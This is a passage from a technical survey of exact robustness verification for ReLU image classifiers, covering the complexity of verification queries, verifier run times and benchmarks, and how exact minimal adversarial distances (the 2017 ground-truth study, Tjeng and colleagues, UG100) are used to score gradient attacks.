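Deng and colleagues left another tool, auto_LiRPA, out of the comparison because it reported some images as safe despite known attacks within the perturbation budget. Its method is sound, but its code assumes every input is between 0 and 1, and some of the networks use a different scale.

A verifier that only checks fixed budgets can still give an exact L0 distance, because the distance is a whole number. If no change to four or fewer pixels causes a misclassification but some change to five does, the distance is five. Deng and colleagues show several images that are proved safe at one budget and misclassified when the budget grows by one pixel.

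## What the computation costs

A complete verifier can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to several days to answer one decision query, even on networks of the same size. Complexity theory suggests that any method will be slow on some queries, and experiments show which ones.

### Why a decision query is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that the decision query is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to the class NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every yes has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. For a SAT answer, the adversarial example is the proof, since anyone can run the network on it. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) note in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a piecewise-linear system with a solution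 always has one of moderate length, so there is always an adversarial example short enough to serve as the proof. No comparably short proof is known for UNSAT answers in general.

To show that the query is at least as hard as the rest of NP, it is enough to turn a known hard problem into a query. The usual choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. A compact translation comes from Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not X" has the value 1 − x. For a clause whose three terms have the values p, q and s, four ReLUs compute

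⅔ [ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(q − ½) + ReLU(s − ½)] − ReLU((p + q + s)/3 − ⅓).

This gives 1/3 − 0 with one true term, 2/3 − 1/3 with two, and 1 − 2/3 with three, so a true clause always contributes 1/3. A false clause contributes 0. Any fractional input keeps the value below 1/3, because the expression is equivalent to taking the smaller of 1/3 and the average of the three values, then subtracting a third of their total distance from the nearest whole numbers. It therefore reaches 1/3 only if all three values are 0 or 1 and at least one is 1.

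Now let label B's logit be the sum over all m clauses, and let label A's logit be the constant m/3. At the starting point, where every input is 1/2, B's logit is −m/6, so the network outputs A. The L-infinity ball of radius 1/2 around this point contains every valid input, and B can tie with A only at an assignment that makes all the clauses true. The query at radius 1/2 is therefore SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that always ran in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

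The verification competition uses a similar translation to test verifiers for bugs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 networks built from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the correct answers are known in advance.

The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow or narrow. Soltanalian's networks have a single hidden layer, and Bournez and colleagues prove that the query remains NP-complete for deep networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer.

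### Approximating the distance

Weng and colleagues proved that even approximating the distance is hard in the worst case. They measure a certified lower bound by its approximation ratio, the true distance divided by the bound. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for the L1 distance of a network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. They also state the factor as 0.99 ln n, which is about 6.8 for 1,000 neurons and 9.1 for 10,000, although the theorem concerns the limit of large networks. The proof is a reduction from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a list that together contain every element. Earlier work had shown that set cover is hard to approximate within the same factor.

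When inputs have a limited range, the 3-SAT network gives a stronger result. Its minimal distortion is 1/2 if the formula is satisfiable and infinite if it is not, so any algorithm guaranteed to approximate the distortion within a finite factor could also decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

Weng and colleagues obtained much better bounds in practice, within a factor of two or three of the exact distance on small networks. This is compatible with the results above, because a method can do well on the networks people train without having a guarantee that covers every network.

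### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone does not show that a problem takes exponential time, so Weng and colleagues relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. They used it to derive an explicit lower bound on the time needed to approximate the L1 distance within their factor.

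In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), and Anthropic published its own proof as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Weng and colleagues' explicit time bound assumed the hypothesis, so their argument no longer supports it. The same applies to any other argument that uses the hypothesis to show that verification takes exponential time. Their theorem about the factor of ln n assumes only that P differs from NP, which is still unproven, and the NP-completeness proof needs no assumption.

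A faster 3-SAT algorithm does not by itself make verification faster. The translation above turns formulas into networks, so a fast verifier would give a fast 3-SAT algorithm. Using a 3-SAT algorithm for verification requires a translation from networks to formulas. One exists because verification is in NP, but the formula must encode the network's arithmetic bit by bit and can have far more variables than the network has ReLUs. Suppose the formula for a network with n ReLUs has n² variables. For large n, a subexponential algorithm that takes 2^(v/log v) steps for v variables would take longer on this formula than trying all 2ⁿ phase combinations.

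### Noise on the weights

Some problem instances are hard only because of the exact numbers in them. The simplex method, for example, can take exponentially long on specially constructed linear programs, but small random changes to those programs make it fast on average. If hard verification queries also depended on exact numbers in this way, adding a little noise to the network's weights would make them easy.

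Soltanalian proved in July 2026 that no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every network, even when random noise is added to the network's weights and biases. The average is taken over the noise, which is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/2048 and is added independently to each weight and bias. The original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. The proof assumes that randomized algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

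The proof starts from a stronger form of the hardness of 3-SAT. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With 1,000 clauses, the network's largest output is about 333 in the first case and at most 300 in the second. A threshold of about 317 leaves a margin of nearly 17 on either side, and the noise shifts the output by at most about 9 on average. The margin and the bound on the average shift both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so in larger networks the noise is even less likely to change the answer. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem with high probability.

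The theorem applies to networks that an adversary designs before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard. Fast algorithms remain possible in special cases, including networks with few unstable ReLUs. With k unstable units, a verifier needs at most 2ᵏ linear programs, however many stable units there are.

### Speed comparisons

Replacing Reluplex with mixed-integer programming gave the first large speedup. Tjeng and colleagues compared the two on targeted L-infinity distances for digit classifiers with two and three hidden layers of 20 units, and their verifier was roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster. The exact ratio is uncertain because they ran their verifier on eight 2.2 GHz processors with 8 GB of memory but took the Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues. Hardware differences are unlikely to explain most of the speedup, since eight processors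 can be at most eight times faster than one processor of the same speed.

Incomplete methods were even faster. Weng and colleagues computed their lower bounds more than 10,000 times as fast as Reluplex found exact distances, which would make them roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as the mixed-integer program. But Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified L-infinity bounds were less than half the exact distances even on these small networks, and the gap was larger for deeper networks.

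Later progress is clearest on the aircraft collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. Reluplex's original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

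The best current verifiers still use branch and bound, but they usually propagate linear bounds through the layers instead of solving a linear program for each case. A graphics processor (GPU) can do this for many cases at once. α,β-CROWN, which works this way, won in both 2025 and 2026. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second in 2026.

### Unstable ReLUs and the size of the network

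The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of how much computation a query takes. Tjeng and colleagues checked digit classifiers at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 and counted the units that remained unstable after computing the bounds. "Certified training" here means minimizing a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, while adversarial training uses examples found by attacks.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Mean time |
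|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500, certified by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable units and took almost 40 times as long. The slowest network in the table has 500 ReLUs, about one hundredth as many as the largest. Its average time would have been higher without the 1,200-second limit, which at least 16 percent of its images reached.

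Only unstable units may need splitting, and the looser bounds they cause can make units in later layers unstable. But their number alone doesn't determine the solve time. Having 425 more unstable units made a query 40 times slower, whereas it would have become impossible if each one had doubled the work. Most never need splitting because the relaxation resolves the case first. The time also depends on how many wrong labels the bounds rule out in advance. For the small convolutional networks, this number averaged 6.6 with certified training and 3.1 with adversarial training, and for the 500-unit network it was zero.

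Comparisons between trained networks cannot separate these effects completely. The competition benchmark ReluSplitter comes closer because it changes only the stability of the units. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a program that makes some of a network's stable units unstable without changing the function the network computes. This makes verification harder.

The number of unstable units also grows with the radius, because a larger ball widens the range of each unit's input. In the running example, a query has no unstable units at radius 0.3, one at 0.4 and two at 0.6.

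Verifying a network at a large radius takes a manageable amount of time if the network was trained for that radius. Tjeng and colleagues trained four versions of the small convolutional network for radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and verified each at its own radius. The mean times were 3.5, 7.3, 5.1 and 5.1 seconds, respectively. However, the error on unaltered test images rose with the training radius, from 1.9 percent to 26 percent.

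### Why queries near the true distance are hardest

The smallest margin anywhere in the ball shrinks as the radius grows, reaching zero at the minimal distortion. The error of the relaxation generally grows with the radius, because a larger ball means wider bounds and more unstable units. While the error is smaller than the margin, the verifier can prove safety without splitting. Closer to the minimal distortion, it must keep splitting until the error in every case is smaller than the remaining margin.

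When the radius is just above the minimal distortion, the answer is SAT, but the adversarial examples may occupy a tiny part of the ball. Tjeng and colleagues found that a strong gradient attack was far more likely to miss an example when the image's minimal distortion was close to the radius. At a radius of 0.4, the attack found examples for 39 percent of test images, counting those already misclassified, but examples existed for 49 percent. At larger radii, examples are plentiful, and an attack usually finds one before the verifier has to split anything.

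The two-ReLU network is too simple to show this pattern, since its bounds are exact at every radius. Better evidence comes from how Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) chose difficult test cases in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. They wanted queries that would force a verifier to split, so for each image they bisected the L-infinity radius between 0 and 16/255. If a basic verifier proved a radius safe without splitting, they tried a larger one, and if it found a counterexample without splitting, they tried a smaller one. They kept the first radius at which it had to split. This is nearly the same as searching for the minimal distortion, except that it stops when the queries become hard.

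The procedure produced 690 queries on five classifiers with 512 to 6,756 ReLUs. More than half of the search trees had between 50 and 1,000 nodes. With 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN settled 307 queries, and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT, settled 343. Zhang and colleagues list an eight-core processor and no GPU, which probably slowed α,β-CROWN. They also did not time the same image over a range of radii, so the experiment shows where the difficult queries are but not how running time changes with the radius.

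The paper's own verifier, Oliva, settled 539 of the queries by first exploring the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. An UNSAT answer requires refuting every case, so the order matters little there. In a bisection, a method like this would therefore mainly speed up the queries above the true distance.

Every exact computation must test the hard radii near the true distance, because it has to rule out adversarial examples to within the tolerance of that distance. For a distance of 0.042 and a tolerance of 0.001, the last UNSAT radius lies within about 2.4 percent of the true distance. A tolerance of 0.005 would avoid two or three queries, probably the slowest ones.

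### What current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition gives the best picture of the present scale, though only for fixed queries. Its regular track had 3,373 of them, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, or 94 percent. Many were easy. An intentionally simple program that runs an attack and then computes bounds once, without splitting, settled 1,551. Results on individual benchmarks say more:

| Benchmark | Networks | Average time limit | Settled by the best verifier |
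|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs, aircraft collision avoidance | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CORA | Seven layers of 250 ReLUs, small images | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Convolutional networks for colour images | 360 s | 38 of 60 |

The CORA figure is less impressive than it looks, because the answer to 127 of the 180 queries was a counterexample, and the simple program found all but one of these. The best verifiers proved 25 of the other 53 queries safe. The CIFAR-100 result is more impressive than its percentage suggests, because the benchmark's organizers had removed the queries that a basic bound could prove.

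The last benchmark comes from a larger experiment with six networks trained for certification. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN ran 10,000 queries on each with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and that 2,994 of the 60,000 timed out, about 5 percent. The share was 14 percent for a wide network at a radius of 2/255, but only 1.3 percent for the same architecture trained and tested at 8/255. As in the older digit experiments, training had made the larger radius easier to verify but reduced accuracy, which was 58 percent for the 8/255 network and 85 percent for the 2/255 network.

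Network size can also be a misleading measure of what a verifier can do. As early as 2018, Tjeng and colleagues verified a network with 107,496 ReLUs at a radius of 8/255, with timeouts on only 0.31 percent of the images, but that network misclassified 73 percent of unaltered test images. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer units unstable than a change to the whole image.

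None of these results is a minimal distortion. Exact distances have mostly come from much smaller networks. In 2026, Troxell and colleagues computed them for networks with up to 200 hidden ReLUs, and Elsaleh and colleagues finished fewer than a fifth of their searches with 512 ReLUs.

Part of this gap comes from the repeated queries and from the difficulty of radii near the true distance. Certified training probably adds to it. This training keeps the bounds tight up to a chosen radius, but if an image is safe at that radius, its nearest adversarial example is farther out, where the training did not keep the units stable. A network can therefore be easy to verify at 2/255 even though finding its exact minimal distortion takes a lot of computation. The gap may also reflect research priorities, since most of the work on fast GPU verifiers has focused on queries at a fixed radius.

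### Estimating the cost of a planned run

Parameter counts and published averages are weak predictors, so the practical approach is a pilot run on the network in question:

1. Choose 30 or more inputs at random from those to be measured. Selecting inputs with nearby adversarial examples would make the run look too cheap.
2. For each input, run an attack for the upper end of the bracket and a fast incomplete verifier for the lower end. The width of the bracket and the tolerance give the number of bisection queries.
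3. Count the unstable ReLUs at both ends. If a few dozen remain at the upper end, the exact search has a good chance of finishing. Several hundred call for caution, though the table above includes a network with 312 that averaged 46 seconds.
4. Run the complete search on the pilot inputs, with the intended tolerance and time limit. Timing a single small radius instead would miss the expensive queries.

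Suppose the pilot brackets are 0.05 wide and the tolerance is 0.001, so each search needs six queries. If three queries average 5 seconds and the three nearest the true distance average 200, one input takes 615 seconds. A thousand inputs then take about 171 hours on one machine, or 11 hours on 16 machines, since the inputs are independent. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, the total cannot exceed 1,667 machine-hours. Computing a separate distance for each of nine wrong labels would multiply these figures by about nine.

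The average solve time from a small pilot can be badly off because a few inputs often account for most of the time. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, the solver explored 650 cases per image on average, but the median was 65. If none of 30 pilot inputs times out, the true share of timeouts could still be as high as 10 percent. That would mean 100 timeouts among the thousand inputs, which would add about 28 hours at the 1,000-second limit above.

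If many pilot inputs time out, it is usually better to change the queries before changing the time limit. A coarser tolerance removes the hardest queries, and a single query at a radius of practical interest may answer the original question. If the network can still be retrained, Tjeng and colleagues suggest rewarding stable ReLUs during training and setting many of the weights to zero. However, either change produces a different network, and distances computed for it don't apply to the old one.

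## The ground-truth adversarial examples and their uses

An exact search returns an adversarial image and its distance from the original. The image is a ground-truth adversarial example if it comes with a proof that no closer one exists, up to a stated tolerance. Researchers can score an attack by how much farther from the original its examples lie than the ground-truth example, and a defence by how much it increases the distance from the original to the nearest adversarial example.

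### The 2017 study

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "ground-truth adversarial examples" for the images that their bisection searches with Reluplex returned. They released the paper as *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* in September 2017 and retitled it *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* when they revised it in February 2018. The measurements given here are the same in both versions.

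The experiments used ten images from the MNIST test set. For each image, they looked for the nearest adversarial example that the network classified as each of the nine wrong digits, which makes 90 searches. Covering two networks and two norms brought the total to 360 searches. The plain network had three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights, and it classified 97 percent of digits correctly. The other network was a copy trained adversarially with a method by Madry and colleagues.

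The table compares the Carlini-Wagner attack's examples, from which the searches started, with the verifier's results. For a search that timed out, the table uses the upper end of the last search interval.

| Network and norm | Searches included | Attack's mean distance | Verifier's mean distance | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, L-infinity | 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| | All 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
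| Plain, L1 | 6 finished | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| | All 90 | 7.551 | 7.492 | 3.3% |
| Trained, L-infinity | 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| | All 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |
| Trained, L1 | 64 finished | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
| | All 90 | 8.187 | 8.128 | 4.5% |

Only the rows for finished searches give minimal distances. The rows for all 90 searches include upper bounds, which make the attack look better than it is. For the plain network in L-infinity, the gains of 11.6 percent for finished searches and 6.0 percent for all 90 imply that the 52 unfinished searches improved on the attack by only about 2 percent on average. This is probably because Reluplex ran out of time, since nothing shows that the attack was nearly optimal on those images.

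The last column does not match the percentage drop between the two means. A drop from 0.042 to 0.038 is 9.5 percent, but the column lists 11.6. For the six finished L1 searches on the plain network, the drop is 10.8 percent, but the column lists 34.9. The column appears to average the percentage gain of each example, which gives near and distant examples equal weight. For example, if the attack's distances are 1 and 10 and the true ones are 0.5 and 10, the gains are 50 percent and zero. Their average is 25 percent, although the mean distance falls by less than 5 percent.

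The gains also seem to be fractions of the attack's distance. If the nearest example is 11.6 percent closer than the attack's, the attack's example is about 13 percent farther away than necessary. This would explain why the paper's conclusion says the attack is within 6.6 to 13 percent of optimal, while its main text gives 6.2 and 11.6 percent. The true gaps may be slightly larger than the reported ones, because the tolerance of 0.001 is 2.6 percent of a distance of 0.038.

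Only six searches finished, which Carlini and colleagues acknowledge is too few to support a conclusion. Those six were also not typical, because their attack examples were an average L1 distance of 1.94 from the original inputs, compared with about 8 for the 84 searches that did not finish.

### Why the attack misses the nearest example

The gap averaged 12 percent, but in many cases the nearest example was 30 or 40 percent closer than the best one the attack had found. Gradient descent stops at a local minimum, where no small change brings the example closer, even if a nearer example exists in another direction. When Carlini and colleagues started the attack a small step from the original image towards the known nearest example, it reached that example much more often. The gradient at the original image therefore often pointed in a different direction.

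Adding a third ReLU to the running example reproduces this effect. Let c = ReLU(−x₁ − 0.1), and let B's logit be a + 2b + 10c. At (0, 0), c is inactive, so the gradient is the same as before and points towards larger values of both inputs. An L-infinity attack that follows it ends at (5/7, 5/7), at a distance of 0.714, and cannot improve on this point with small changes. In the direction (−t, t), B's logit is

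(1 − t) + 10(t − 0.1) = 9t

once t exceeds 0.1, and it reaches 4 at t = 4/9. The nearest adversarial example is therefore (−4/9, 4/9), which is 38 percent closer than the attack's. If the attack starts at (−0.11, 0.11), a quarter of the way there, c is already active and the gradient leads to the nearest example.

When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong digit, it often did badly for the others too. For the image of a 9 on the trained network, the nearest L-infinity examples were between 21 and 47 percent closer than the attack's. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at the start led away from the nearest example for most of the wrong digits. The 90 searches are therefore not independent tests of the attack, and ten images are a small sample for estimating its average gap.

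### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial examples much farther away. Across the 35 L-infinity searches that finished on both networks, the mean distance was 0.039 on the plain network and 0.165 on the adversarially trained one, a factor of 4.2. Carlini and colleagues call this a 423 percent improvement, but the increase is 323 percent. The attack's examples were farther away than the nearest ones by a similar margin on both networks, 12.3 and 11.2 percent, so the training had not simply taught the network to defeat gradient attacks. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest example was closer on the adversarially trained network, by 12.8 percent on average. That network was also easier to verify, even though its searches started from larger distances. The researchers suspected that it used the nonlinearity of its ReLUs less, so they counted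 the units that changed phase between each image and its adversarial example. They found no significant difference between the networks and left the question open. The idea may still be partly right, because their count compares only two inputs, while a verifier must consider every unit that can change phase anywhere in the ball.

### Which examples a fixed-radius attack misses

Evaluations at a fixed radius usually rely on projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps from a random point in the ball and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Researchers can use exact distances to identify the images on which PGD fails.

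Tjeng and colleagues did this for the four digit-classifying networks they had verified at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For each network, they took the test images that had an adversarial example within the radius and grouped them by minimal distortion, in steps of 0.01. They then ran PGD on each image from a single random starting point. PGD almost always succeeded when the minimal distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimal distortion approached the radius. PGD also tended to do worse on networks trained for larger radii, even among images with the same minimal distortion.

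A run succeeds only if gradient descent leads from its starting point to an adversarial example. There may be few such starting points if the nearest adversarial example is just inside the edge of the ball.

The effect on reported error rates can be large. The errors in the table below include images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. The last column excludes these images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images that PGD missed.

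| Radius | Error on unaltered images | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

Each row is a different network, trained for the radius it was tested at, so the trend may come from the training as well as the radius. PGD missed 12 percent at a radius of 0.1 for an adversarially trained network with two layers of 200 units.

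Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this weakness. A network whose nearest adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the test radius would look robust to PGD but still be vulnerable. One precaution that takes little compute is to run the attack in a somewhat larger ball and then shrink the perturbations it finds, which can uncover some of the examples near the edge.

### Attacks scored against exact L2 distances

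In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) compared the L2 distances found by four attacks with the exact minimum distances from a mixed-integer program. They used the first 50 MNIST test images and two small networks, one with a hidden layer of 50 units and the other with hidden layers of 50 and 15 units. The searches were untargeted. The table gives the attack's distance divided by the exact one, so a ratio of 1 means the attack found the minimum distance.

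| Attack | One hidden layer: mean, worst | Two hidden layers: mean, worst |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.12, 1.61 | 1.14, 1.60 |
| L-BFGS | 1.27, 2.29 | 1.02, 1.35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.03, 1.45 | 1.07, 1.45 |
| Croce and Hein's own | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

DeepFool repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation and steps to the boundary of that approximation. L-BFGS is a general optimization method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. It was the worst of the four attacks on one network and second best on the other, so a ranking from a single network is weak evidence of how the attacks will rank on another.

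The Carlini-Wagner attack came closer to the optimum here than in the 2017 study, probably because it was designed for L2. Its worst example on each network was still 45 percent farther away than the optimum. On the network where it did best, about 70 percent of its examples were close to optimal and the rest were noticeably farther away. A low average is therefore weak evidence that the attack's example for any particular image is close to optimal.

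Croce and Hein's attack uses linear regions instead of gradients. It starts from DeepFool's example, picks random points around the original image and the best examples found so far, and solves for the nearest adversarial point in the linear region containing each point. With their settings, it checks at most 1,531 regions, which took about two seconds per image on one network and less than half a second on the other. It found the optimum for all 50 images on both networks. Confirming this required the mixed-integer program, because searching randomly chosen regions can't rule out a closer example in the others.

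Croce and Hein also tested larger networks, for which they had no exact distances. Their attack beat Carlini-Wagner in 17 of the paper's 18 comparisons, by up to 9 percent. On a large network, such a result shows only that the older attack was at least that far from the optimum, since the nearest adversarial example could be closer than the one either attack found.

A common substitute for the exact distance is the best result from any attack in the comparison. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) ranks attacks this way on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. It measures robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, which is lower for stronger attacks. In L-infinity, robust accuracy under PGD was on average 1.85 percentage points higher than under the best attack. In L1, the gap was 20.35 points, so an attack that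 is strong in one norm may be weak in another.

This measure cannot detect an example that every attack misses. On Tjeng and colleagues' network for radius 0.4, PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was 9.8 points above the exact value. If the other attacks had missed the same images, comparing the attacks would have put PGD's error at zero.

### UG100: exact distances for thousands of images

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) reports the largest of these comparisons. It tests whether ordinary attacks could replace exact verification when a system has to check each input as it arrives. Marro and Lombardi computed exact L-infinity distances for 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images and compared them with the results of seven attacks. They call the resulting collection UG100.

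The 18 networks, nine for each dataset, combine three small architectures with three training methods: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training that also encourages stable ReLUs and removes some weights and units. They have between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. Larger networks would have taken the solver too long, so accuracy is modest, at 84 to 96 percent on MNIST and 32 to 56 percent on CIFAR-10.

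MIPVerify computed the exact distances. To allow for numerical error, the solver first searched a box 1.05 times as wide as the distance of the closest example found by the attacks, then 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times as wide, stopping at the first box in which it found an adversarial example. If it could not prove the minimum within two minutes, it was run again for up to two hours. The whole project, including test runs and the attacks, took about 45,000 core-hours, or a little over one core-hour per image-network pair.

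The solver proved the minimum for 88 percent of the MNIST searches and 84 percent of the CIFAR-10 searches, and Marro and Lombardi excluded the rest from their comparison. The share ranged from 56 percent on one CIFAR-10 network to 100 percent on the three smallest networks. If attacks also do worse on the images that are hard for the solver, the results below somewhat overstate how well the attacks perform.

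| Attack | Excess over the exact distance, MNIST | Excess, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| Fast gradient method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Closest example from all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

PGD and the closely related basic iterative method did best on MNIST, but DeepFool was well ahead on CIFAR-10. Results also depended on the attack's settings. The Brendel-Bethge attack's excess on CIFAR-10 fell from 509 to 51 percent with fewer steps and a higher learning rate, so testing only the first setting would have led to the wrong conclusion about the attack.

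Taking the closest example from several attacks helped a great deal, because the attacks failed on different images. On MNIST, combining PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Brendel-Bethge cut the excess over the exact distance to 4.7 percent, less than half that of the best single attack. The fast gradient method and uniform noise added nothing once the other five attacks were included. More computation did not help much. A faster version of all seven attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer and came within 4.7 percent of the exact distances on MNIST and 2.0 percent on CIFAR-10.

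The gap still depended on the network. For the full pool of attacks, it ranged from 0.3 percent on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.8 percent on an adversarially trained MNIST network. Marro and Lombardi also report that the pool's distance was within 1/255 of the exact one for 80 percent of MNIST images and 98 percent of CIFAR-10 images. Although 1/255 is the smallest possible difference between two pixel values in an ordinary image file, it is a loose standard when the distances themselves are small. Even the fast gradient method met it for 69 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, though its distances exceeded the exact ones by an average of 32 percent.

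### Estimating an exact distance from an attack

An attack that always overestimates the distance by 10 percent would be as useful for measuring it as an exact solver, since dividing the result by 1.1 would give the exact distance. Marro and Lombardi therefore tested how predictable the overestimate is. Within each network, a linear function of the attack distance explained about 99 percent of the variation in the exact distance.

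They also fitted a more cautious line, meant to lie below 99 percent of the exact distances. On held-out images, about 1 percent of the exact distances fell below this line, as intended, in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack setting, and about 4 percent did in the remaining one. A second line, meant to lie above 99 percent of the exact distances, was less reliable and in the worst case lay above only 90 percent.

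These estimates could save a lot of computation, because a user could compute exact distances for only a sample of images, then run the attacks on the rest and correct the results. But the correction gives no guarantee for any single image, and an input that differs from the sample may not follow the same line. The correction also requires exact distances on the network in question, so it can't be used on the large networks where a substitute would be most useful. Applying a small network's correction to a large one would assume that attacks are equally close to optimal on both, which is doubtful given the variation among these 18 small networks.

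### What is still available

Marro and Lombardi (2022) released version 1.0.1 of the *UG100 Dataset* in July 2022 as an open 2.5 GB download. It contains the adversarial examples from MIPVerify and all seven attacks, their distances, and the solver's bounds and running times. The code and trained networks are also public, under the MIT licence. The MaRDI portal also lists the dataset, under the title *UG100 Dataset*.

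Anyone scoring a new attack on UG100 needs the trained networks as well as the images, because each distance is valid for only one network. Unfinished searches are also usable because the solver gives a lower bound on the minimum distance. If that bound is 0.04 and the new attack finds an example at 0.05, the attack's distance is at most 25 percent above the minimum. An attack distance clearly below the proved bound means there is an error in the example, the bound or the way the attack and the solver load the network.

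The examples from the 2017 study are harder to get. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they intended to publish their data and encouraged others to test new attacks on it, but there appears to be no public copy. The website of Clark Barrett, one of the four researchers, lists the work as a technical report and links only to the paper. The paper's appendix has pictures of the examples, but they are not precise enough to measure distances to within 0.001. Recomputing the examples would require the weights of the two original networks.

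For some of Tjeng and colleagues' networks, it is easier to compute new examples than to find the old ones, because the paper lists sources for the weights, including those of the small digit classifiers with 20 units per layer. For the networks trained at radii of 0.2 and 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues give the training code's version, the settings and the random seed. A user can check a new installation of MIPVerify by comparing its results with the distances in the MIPVerify tutorial.

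## Checking that an answer is minimal

Reporting a minimal distance means claiming that the returned point is adversarial and that no adversarial point is closer. Anyone can test the first claim by running the network on the point and measuring its distance from x₀. No number of forward passes can establish the second, so it depends on a verifier's UNSAT answers or a solver's lower bound.

The first test can be unreliable because the nearest adversarial point usually lies on the decision boundary, where two labels tie, and a tiny rounding error can decide which label the computer outputs. In the running example, B's logit at (5/7, 5/7) is exactly 4, but a computer stores 5/7 as the nearest binary fraction, so the computed logit may be slightly above or below 4. Testing a point slightly farther out avoids this problem. At (0.715, 0.715), B's logit is 4.005, and the distance has grown by less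 than 0.001.

Errors in the second claim are harder to notice because a false UNSAT comes with nothing to test, whereas a forward pass on the point returned with a false SAT reveals the error.

### What "exact" can hide

The most visible source of error is the bisection tolerance. Carlini and colleagues used 0.001, which is 2.6 percent of their mean distance but would be 20 percent of a distance of 0.005. Setting the tolerance as a percentage of the distance prevents such large relative errors at small distances. For a distance of 0.038, a tolerance of 1 percent takes at most two more queries than a tolerance of 0.001. With either kind of tolerance, two distances that differ by less than the tolerance can't be reliably ranked.

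A mixed-integer solver's optimality gap has the same effect, so the proved lower bound belongs in the record beside the distance.

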